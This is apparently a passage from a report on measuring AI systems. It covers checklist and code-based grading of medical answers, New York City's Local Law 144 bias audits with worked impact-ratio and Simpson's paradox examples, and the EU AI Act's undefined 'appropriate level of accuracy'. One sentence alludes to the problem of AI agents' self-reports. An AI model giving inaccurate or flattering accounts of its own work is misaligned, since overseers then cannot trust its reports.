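Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to stop training in time without a second grader. They measured how likely the model was, without seeing the checklist, to write the kind of answer it wrote when shown the checklist. In the medical runs with the weak grader, stopping when this measure peaked gave a panel score at most 0.13% below the best, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% below when stopping at the peak of the training grader's score. The measure works for deciding when to stop, but it can't identify criteria missing from the checklist.

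**Executable criteria** replace the model grader with code. Dhole and colleagues tested their Python checks on pairs of HealthBench answers, one of them by a physician. The best set of checks ranked the physician's answer higher 53% of the time, and the worst 40%. A small model applying the written criteria did so 52% of the time, and GPT-5.5 with no criteria 64%. The study used a few general criteria, such as accuracy, rather than the detailed ones physicians had written for each conversation, which might translate into code better. Still, checks that perform this close to chance can't be trusted to grade medical answers, even if their results are consistent.

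Mahmoud and colleagues propose giving more weight to errors, adding penalties for specific faults, and updating the checklists as the model changes during training. None of these changes adds what the checklist is missing. Someone would have to read the new answers to find the faults worth penalising, and for medical advice those readers should include physicians.

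## Measuring bias in hiring tools under New York City law

Under New York City law, an auditor measures bias in a hiring tool by calculating a single ratio for each group of applicants, whereas HealthBench uses 48,562 criteria to define a good medical answer. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers from screening applicants or candidates for promotion with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Enforcement began on July 5, 2023.

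The objective is an unbiased hiring tool. The law names a narrower construct, disparate impact, which means that a practice disadvantages one group, intentionally or not.

### From "not biased" to an impact ratio

Some tools select applicants, for example by choosing which CVs go forward to an interview. For these, the auditor calculates:

selection rate = number of people selected from the group ÷ number who applied

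impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75.

Other tools give every applicant a score. The auditor then finds the median score of the whole sample and uses a different rate:

scoring rate = number of people in the group who score above the median ÷ number in the group

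impact ratio = scoring rate of the group ÷ scoring rate of the highest-scoring group

The auditor makes these comparisons between men and women, among seven racial and ethnic groups, and among the 14 combinations of sex and race or ethnicity, such as Black women. The required minimum doesn't include comparisons by age or disability.

People usually compare the result with 0.8, following the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that grew out of federal guidelines on employee selection. *Null Compliance* (2024) explains that a selection rate below four fifths of the comparison group's raises a presumption of disparate impact and warrants further investigation. The ratio alone doesn't establish whether anyone has discriminated, even if it is above 0.8.

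The 0.75 in the example would therefore look suspicious, but it could easily be due to chance. If the tool selected every applicant with the same 35% probability, the numbers selected from 100 men and 100 women would still differ by at least ten about one time in six. With 1,000 men and 1,000 women, chance would almost never produce such a large gap in selection rates. The ratio is 0.75 in both cases, so a reader also needs the number of applicants, which the employer has to publish.

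### A measurement without a pass mark

Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio that a tool must meet. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an FAQ from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, states that employers don't have to take any specific action because of an audit's results. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.2 and keep using the tool. Federal, state and city laws against discrimination still apply, but other agencies and the courts enforce those.

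In an example from the city's rules, an employer uses a tool to score applicants for "culture fit". 25% of Asian women score above the median, compared with 75% of Hispanic men, which gives an impact ratio of 0.33. The example presents this as a properly conducted audit and mentions no consequence.

The rule doesn't seem to have changed in 2026. The city's page, NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, still gives the version that took effect in July 2023. A newer law, City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026), orders a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees but does not change the audit or its formulas.

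### How the ratio can mislead

The rules let an auditor combine data from several employers that use the same tool. An employer can rely on the combined audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. The department adds that the employers don't need to be hiring for the same type of job. Suppose two of them pool their data:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
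|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 80 of 100 (80%) | 8 of 10 (80%) | 1.0 |
| Employer B | 1 of 10 (10%) | 10 of 100 (10%) | 1.0 |
| Both together | 81 of 110 (73.6%) | 18 of 110 (16.4%) | 0.22 |

Each employer selects men and women at the same rate. But most of the men applied to the employer that selects nearly everyone, and most of the women applied to the one that selects hardly anyone, so the combined selection rates suggest severe bias against women. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.

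Pooling can also hide bias, which is worse for applicants:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer C | 8 of 10 (80%) | 56 of 100 (56%) | 0.70 |
| Employer D | 50 of 100 (50%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 0.40 |
| Both together | 58 of 110 (52.7%) | 58 of 110 (52.7%) | 1.0 |

Both employers could publish the perfect ratio in the last row, and a woman applying to either would have no way to tell that the tool favours men there.

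The formula for scores ignores how far above the median people are. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, but those men all score in the 90s and those women in the 60s. The impact ratio is 1.0, but if the employer interviews the 20 highest scorers, all 20 will be men. *Local Law 144* (2023), a paper published before the city adopted its final rule, showed that the measures then proposed for scoring tools underestimate bias in a range of theoretical cases.

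The ratio is unstable for small groups. In another sample audit in the City of New York's rules, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, which gives them a ratio of 0.79. One more selection would raise it to 0.90. The 0.79 is the only ratio below 0.8 in that audit, and the auditor could have left it out because the rules make the ratio optional for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The employer would still have to publish the group's size and selection rate, so a reader could calculate the ratio.

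The calculation excludes applicants who don't state their sex or race, and auditors may not use software to guess the missing details. The same sample audit leaves out 250 people for this reason and includes 2,571 whose details are known. The ratio comparing men and women would stay above 0.8 however the 250 were divided. But the ratio for Black applicants is 0.84, and it would fall below 0.8 if 22 of the 250 were Black applicants whom the tool had rejected.

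Finally, a tool can get an excellent ratio without assessing anyone. If it picks applicants at random, every group has the same chance, so with enough applicants all the ratios will be close to 1.0. The employer would learn nothing about who can do the job, and a rejected applicant might well consider the process unfair even though it was unbiased. The New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) makes the broader point that these audits don't evaluate whether a tool works as advertised or accurately assesses the abilities a job requires.

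### Few employers published an audit

*Null Compliance* tested whether job seekers could find these audits. In autumn 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. After checking the students' findings and emailing the employers, the researchers counted 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about a tool. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York, 14 had published an audit.

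These figures don't show that the other 373 employers broke the law. Some may not use such tools, and others may notify applicants by email, which the students couldn't see because they didn't apply for jobs. The sample was also mostly employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about, for example, warehouse work.

The main difficulty is that employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use the same tool and only one may need an audit. Outsiders can't see how much weight an employer gives a score, so they can't treat a missing audit as evidence of a violation. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this situation. Of the 26 employers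 that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

Only 9 of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. However, *Null Compliance* also cites interviews from *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), in which people in the audit industry said that many, if not most, tools on the market violate the rule. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then chose not to post it. One employer had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search, though it may have stopped using the tool.

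Withholding a bad result can make financial sense. The maximum penalty is $1,500 per violation, and each day of use counts as a separate violation, so a full year of violations would cost at most about $547,500. Publishing a low ratio could help someone bring a discrimination case that costs far more. Employers with worse results had good reason to keep them private, so finding only nine low ratios in 386 is weak evidence that hiring tools in New York are fair.

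### What the published audits leave out

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all 116 audits they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They identified four main weaknesses: missing demographic data, unclear pooling, questionable use of test data, and measures that don't reflect how employers use the tools.

Gerchick and colleagues show that the audited tools could often violate the four-fifths rule once we account for the possible effect of applicants whose sex or race is unknown, as in the calculation with the 250 people above. This doesn't prove that the tools are biased, since the missing applicants could also have done better than average. But a ratio slightly above 0.8 isn't reassuring if it leaves out many applicants.

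"Test data" is any data that doesn't come from real use of the tool. An employer may rely on it when real use hasn't produced enough data for a statistically significant audit. The department hasn't defined statistical significance for this purpose or set requirements for the test data. The only safeguard is that the employer must explain where the data came from.

The rules also leave open what the auditor should measure. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that an audit may cover the tool alone, the whole hiring process or part of it. If a tool ranks applicants and a recruiter then picks from the list, audits of different scope could give different ratios for the same vacancy.

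### What state auditors found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, published a report on the city's enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller judged the enforcement ineffective. The city had found one problem when it reviewed 32 companies' published audits, while state auditors found at least 17 potential problems among the same companies.

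Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 17 potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting. Their firm offers help with such audits, so it has an interest in stricter enforcement, but their account of the main figures matches DLA Piper's. The violations are unproven, and some of the 32 companies may have had more than one. The companies came from lists of employers that had already published an audit, so the comparison couldn't reveal anything about employers that use a tool and publish nothing.

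The city relied mainly on complaints to find those employers, and the small number it received is poor evidence of compliance. When state auditors made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. Applicants are also unlikely to complain about a tool if they don't know it assessed them.

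In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025) had already told a City Council committee that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to fill the gap when the law passed. After the state audit, the department agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints.

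That may be changing. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm briefing from November, reports that a new commissioner is taking a more aggressive approach and that the department has more money, more staff and a new research division. The firm advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use.

### Whether the number is the problem

The impact ratio has a reasonable defence. A fixed formula prevents auditors from choosing whichever measure makes the client look best, and it is simple enough for outsiders to check and contest. On this view, the law's failures come from its scope and enforcement, and the city could correct both without changing the formula.

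Because every audit must report the same quantities, Gerchick and colleagues could combine them in an open dataset and test how much the missing applicants might matter, although the documents were hard to find and process. State auditors could identify potential violations because the rules specify what an audit must contain. Such checks would be harder under the EU's AI Act, which requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" but leaves the choice of measure open. They would be harder still in Connecticut. A law that takes effect there in October 2027 requires employers to tell people about these tools but, according to Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), doesn't require a bias audit. Connecticut courts may consider evidence of testing in a discrimination case, but applicants won't have a published ratio to start from.

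Scope also looks like the largest single problem, since a better formula wouldn't have helped the Cornell researchers determine which of the 373 employers without an audit were using a tool. *Null Compliance* proposes that the law should cover any system that reduces an applicant's data to a score or ranking, however much weight the employer claims to give it. It also recommends a common public repository for the audits.

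But the defence understates the flaws in the measurement. Employers C and D could follow every rule under the strictest enforcement and still publish a ratio of 1.0, as could the employer that interviews only the 20 men with the highest scores. The formula for selection rates is sound enough when the data comes from one employer filling one kind of job, so the city could keep it and require separate results for each employer and type of job. For scoring tools, the city could replace the median with the cut-off the employer uses. Separate results would cover fewer people and vary more by chance, so readers would have to pay more attention to the number of applicants.

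*Null Compliance* also suggests setting a minimum ratio, even an arbitrary one. This would give the audit a consequence, but it would also turn the ratio into a target. In the example with 40 men and 30 women, the employer could reach 0.8 by interviewing two more women chosen at random. The two women would benefit, but interviewing them wouldn't fix whatever made the tool rank women lower.

It also proposes that employers report on the alternative to the tool, which would make the existing numbers more useful. A ratio of 0.75 is a reason to avoid the tool if human recruiters at the same company achieve 0.95, but a reason to prefer it if they achieve 0.6. At present, an applicant who finds an audit can't tell which is the case.

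## The EU's requirement of an appropriate level of accuracy

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to "achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Unlike New York's law, the Act doesn't prescribe a formula, and it doesn't define an appropriate level.

Some systems count as high-risk because of their use, for example in hiring, education or law enforcement. Others are part of a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a medical device. In both cases the duty falls mainly on the provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market.

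### From the law to a listed standard

EU product laws usually state the result they want and leave the technical details to standards. For the AI Act, this takes five steps:

1. The Act states the objective.
2. The European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, to write standards for it.
3. Their joint committee, JTC 21, drafts the standards. Its experts come from industry, universities and civil society, and join through their national standards bodies, which later vote on the draft.
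4. The Commission reviews each finished standard against the Act.
5. If the standard passes, the Commission lists it in the EU's Official Journal.

A provider that follows a listed standard, called a harmonised standard, gains a "presumption of conformity". According to the European Commission, this shifts the burden of proof to the authority, which must show that a system it doubts breaks the law. Standards remain voluntary, but a provider that doesn't follow them must demonstrate compliance another way.

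The second step did not make "appropriate" more precise. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025) defines accuracy broadly, as a system's ability to perform its intended task, and warns against confusing this with "statistical accuracy", which is only one possible metric. But it repeats the phrase "appropriate level", which the legislators had left the Commission to define. It then leaves the decision largely to companies by asking the committee for standards that make providers "select, declare, and reliably measure" their own metrics and levels.

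### Which standards exist

By October 2026 the Commission had listed one standard, EN 18286, and the others were still in development, according to *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament briefing updated that month. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, gives 14 October as the date EN 18286 took legal effect.

EN 18286 covers quality management, meaning how a provider organises and documents its work. In its article CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), the consumer group ANEC praises the standard for turning legal requirements into "practical processes which can be verified". Adam Leon Smith explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that "quality" here means compliance with the Act. A provider that follows EN 18286 therefore gets a presumption of conformity for its management system, but not for the accuracy of its products.

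CEN released drafts on risk management and logging for comment in May 2026. The accuracy standard seems to be further behind. Accuracy and robustness used to share a draft, but JTC 21 has moved accuracy into a separate document, prEN 18229-4. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, gives the project's starting date as 4 August 2026.

The delays have already changed the law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July and known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gives late standards as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties:

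| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under EU safety law, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

A provider that lawfully sells even one unit of a model before the relevant date can generally keep selling that model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design doesn't change.

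The accuracy standard may miss the first of these dates too. EN 18286 took almost a year to go from the start of its public enquiry to the Official Journal. At that pace, the accuracy draft would have to enter public enquiry by mid-December 2026 to be listed there before December 2027.

### Why accuracy is not one quantity

Suppose a hospital tests 1,000 people for a disease that 10 of them have. Tool A labels everyone healthy. It is right about 990 people, so its statistical accuracy is 99%, but it misses all 10 people who have the disease. Tool B finds 9 of the 10 and raises 50 false alarms. It is right about 9 ill people and 940 healthy ones, so its accuracy is 94.9%.

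Two other metrics show the difference:

precision = ill people flagged ÷ everyone flagged

recall = ill people flagged ÷ everyone who is ill

Tool B's precision is 9 ÷ 59, or 15%, so about five in six of the people it flags are healthy. Its recall is 9 ÷ 10, or 90%. A more cautious tool, C, might find 6 of the ill people and raise only 4 false alarms.

| | Tool A | Tool B | Tool C |
|---|---|---|---|
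| Ill people found | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| False alarms | 0 | 50 | 4 |
| Accuracy | 99.0% | 94.9% | 99.2% |
| Precision | Undefined | 15% | 60% |
| Recall | 0% | 90% | 60% |

Tool C has the best accuracy and precision, and Tool B has the best recall. All three providers could advertise an accuracy of about 95% or more.

### Four choices behind an accuracy figure

*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) argues that any such figure depends on four choices, each involving a value judgement. Its main example is software that detects melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, but the choices also apply to the three tools above.

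A provider first has to choose a metric. Statistical accuracy counts a missed illness and a false alarm as equally bad, so it ranks Tool A above Tool B. The provider could instead count each missed illness as U false alarms. Switching from Tool C to Tool B finds three more ill people but also produces 46 more false alarms, so B is better if U is greater than 46 ÷ 3, or about 15. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that even using such a factor is controversial, because it assumes that a patient's death can be weighed against the efficiency of a health service.

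If the provider uses several metrics, it also has to decide whether to combine them. A common choice is the F-score:

F = (1 + β²) × precision × recall ÷ (β² × precision + recall)

A higher β gives recall more weight. With β = 1, Tool C scores 0.60 and Tool B scores 0.26. With β = 2, Tool C still scores 0.60 but Tool B rises to 0.45, and with β = 3 the two are almost tied. Few readers could work out from a β of 2 how many false alarms the provider would accept to find one more ill person. Reporting precision and recall separately makes the trade-off easier to see. The Act requires providers to list and justify their metrics and to report accuracy for particular groups of people, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that it doesn't explicitly require them to report each metric separately.

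The third choice is how to measure, starting with whom to test the tool on. If Tool B were used on patients whom doctors already suspected of having the disease, 100 in 1,000 might be ill. With the same recall and rate of false alarms among healthy people, its precision would rise from 15% to about 66%. A provider could therefore get much higher precision by testing the tool on a different population from the one it will serve.

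A test can match the population on age, sex and ethnicity separately and still include, for example, too few older Black women to show whether the tool works for them. Small numbers also make the overall result uncertain. Tool B's recall of 90% is based on only 10 ill people, and its standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to almost 100%.

Finally, somebody has to set the threshold for a pass. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues consider comparing the tool with a human, but that could mean an average doctor or the best one. The threshold also depends on the tool's role. They argue that a tool that replaces a dermatologist's yearly check of high-risk patients should outperform the dermatologist, while a lower threshold may be enough for one that only supplements visits to a general practitioner.

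The uncertainty from the third choice also affects the fourth. If the threshold for recall is 80%, Tool B passes on its measured recall of 90%, but fails if the whole confidence interval has to lie above 80%. Tool B would meet the stricter rule if it found 90 of 100 ill people, but a representative test would need about 10,000 people to include 100 who are ill.

### Robust in what respect, and against what

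Robustness is just as hard to specify. It roughly means that a system keeps working when conditions change, but *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) shows that no one can test this without first specifying what has to stay stable and which changes the system has to withstand.

Suppose the hospital buys a new scanner, and Tool B now finds 6 ill people instead of 9, with the same 50 false alarms. Its accuracy drops only from 94.9% to 94.6%, but its recall drops from 90% to 60%. The tool is robust if robustness means stable accuracy, but clearly not if it means stable recall.

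The relevant changes also differ between similar systems. Tamponi and colleagues compare two studies in which a neural network looks for disease in medical images. One tested software for detecting kidney cancer against six kinds of attack, in which someone alters an image to mislead the software. The other trained software to detect signs of tuberculosis on chest X-rays from a Chinese hospital and tested it on American ones. Both measured how much performance dropped, but passing one test would be weak evidence of how the software would do on the other.

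Tamponi and colleagues argue that the existing and planned robustness standards are too general to guide these decisions. The standards deal almost exclusively with neural networks and treat them as a single category, whatever the application. The Commission's research centre wants a small number of standards that apply across sectors and are also clear enough to guide specific uses, but Tamponi and colleagues consider this hardly feasible. Their paper predates the latest drafts, but the accuracy draft is also "not specific to any particular sector", according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*.

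### Checking the process or fixing a number

An assessor can use a general standard to check whether a provider chose a metric, gave reasons, tested the system and kept records. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the accuracy standard to work like this and to leave the value judgements to providers. In most cases, the provider also assesses its own compliance. Among the listed uses, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, can currently require an outside assessor. A company that sells a hiring tool in the EU can therefore do its own assessment, whereas New York requires an independent audit.

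This repeats the problem of agents' self-reports at the company level, since the same company builds the system, chooses the measure, sets the threshold and announces a pass. The company has to write down its reasons, and it risks a fine of up to €15 million if an authority finds a violation. But the authority would have to argue that the level of accuracy was inappropriate without a number to compare it with. If the company had followed a listed accuracy standard, the authority would also bear the burden of proof.

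A fixed threshold would make violations easier to prove, but no single number suits every use. A minimum precision of 50% would ban Tool B, even though a false alarm might lead only to a harmless second test. The same minimum would allow a police tool that flagged one innocent person for every guilty one. In an example from Tamponi and colleagues, a filter that selects videos for children should favour precision, because showing a harmful video is worse than excluding a harmless one. In another of their examples, a shop that wants to catch most shoplifters may prefer recall and tolerate some false alerts.

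A fixed minimum that is demanding today may also be far below what ordinary products achieve in three years, and standards are slow to revise. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues conclude that uniform thresholds can't work. Their argument is convincing for a rule that covers everything from exam grading to cancer detection, but it doesn't rule out a minimum recall for melanoma software used in one particular role.

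### Standards for particular sectors, and who should decide

Tamponi and colleagues propose a middle course with two layers of standards. General standards would define terms and principles, while sector-specific standards would list likely risks and help providers choose suitable tests and metrics. To keep the guidance current, the standards organisations would maintain a public collection of recommended methods and benchmarks, and providers could propose additions between official revisions.

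The Commission's request permits specifications for particular sectors and asks, "where justified", for accuracy metrics specific to certain systems. So far, the work on specific tasks consists of technical reports on computer vision and language processing. These reports group systems by technology, so the vision report could cover both systems that detect melanoma and systems that detect shoplifting, whose errors have very different consequences.

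Even a sector standard requires someone to decide how many false alarms are acceptable for each additional early diagnosis. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues doubt that standards committees will make this decision, because European standardisation usually avoids difficult value judgments. They want providers to make these choices deliberately, document them, and draw on several disciplines. That would improve the documentation, but providers would still have a financial interest in choosing thresholds their products can meet.

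Standards committees have the technical knowledge but a weak claim to speak for patients or job applicants. Trade unions, consumer groups and equality bodies can comment on drafts, but only the national standards bodies can vote. The process is also hard for outsiders to follow. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman called for more openness in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

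The work would be better divided if the public authority responsible for the sector made the value judgement. For melanoma software, a health regulator could hear from patients and doctors, decide which errors are acceptable in each role, and publish its reasons. The standards committee would turn that decision into metrics and test procedures, and the provider would carry out the tests. Someone independent of the provider would check the results, at least where mistakes can cause serious harm.

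Regulators may be slow too, and the right trade-off can differ between places. A region with few dermatologists can handle fewer false alarms. The regulator could therefore set a minimum and let hospitals demand more. Until such rules exist, providers could publish counts, such as 9 of 10 ill people found and 50 false alarms per 1,000 people tested, along with a description of who was tested. Each hospital could then judge the results by the errors that matter most to it.
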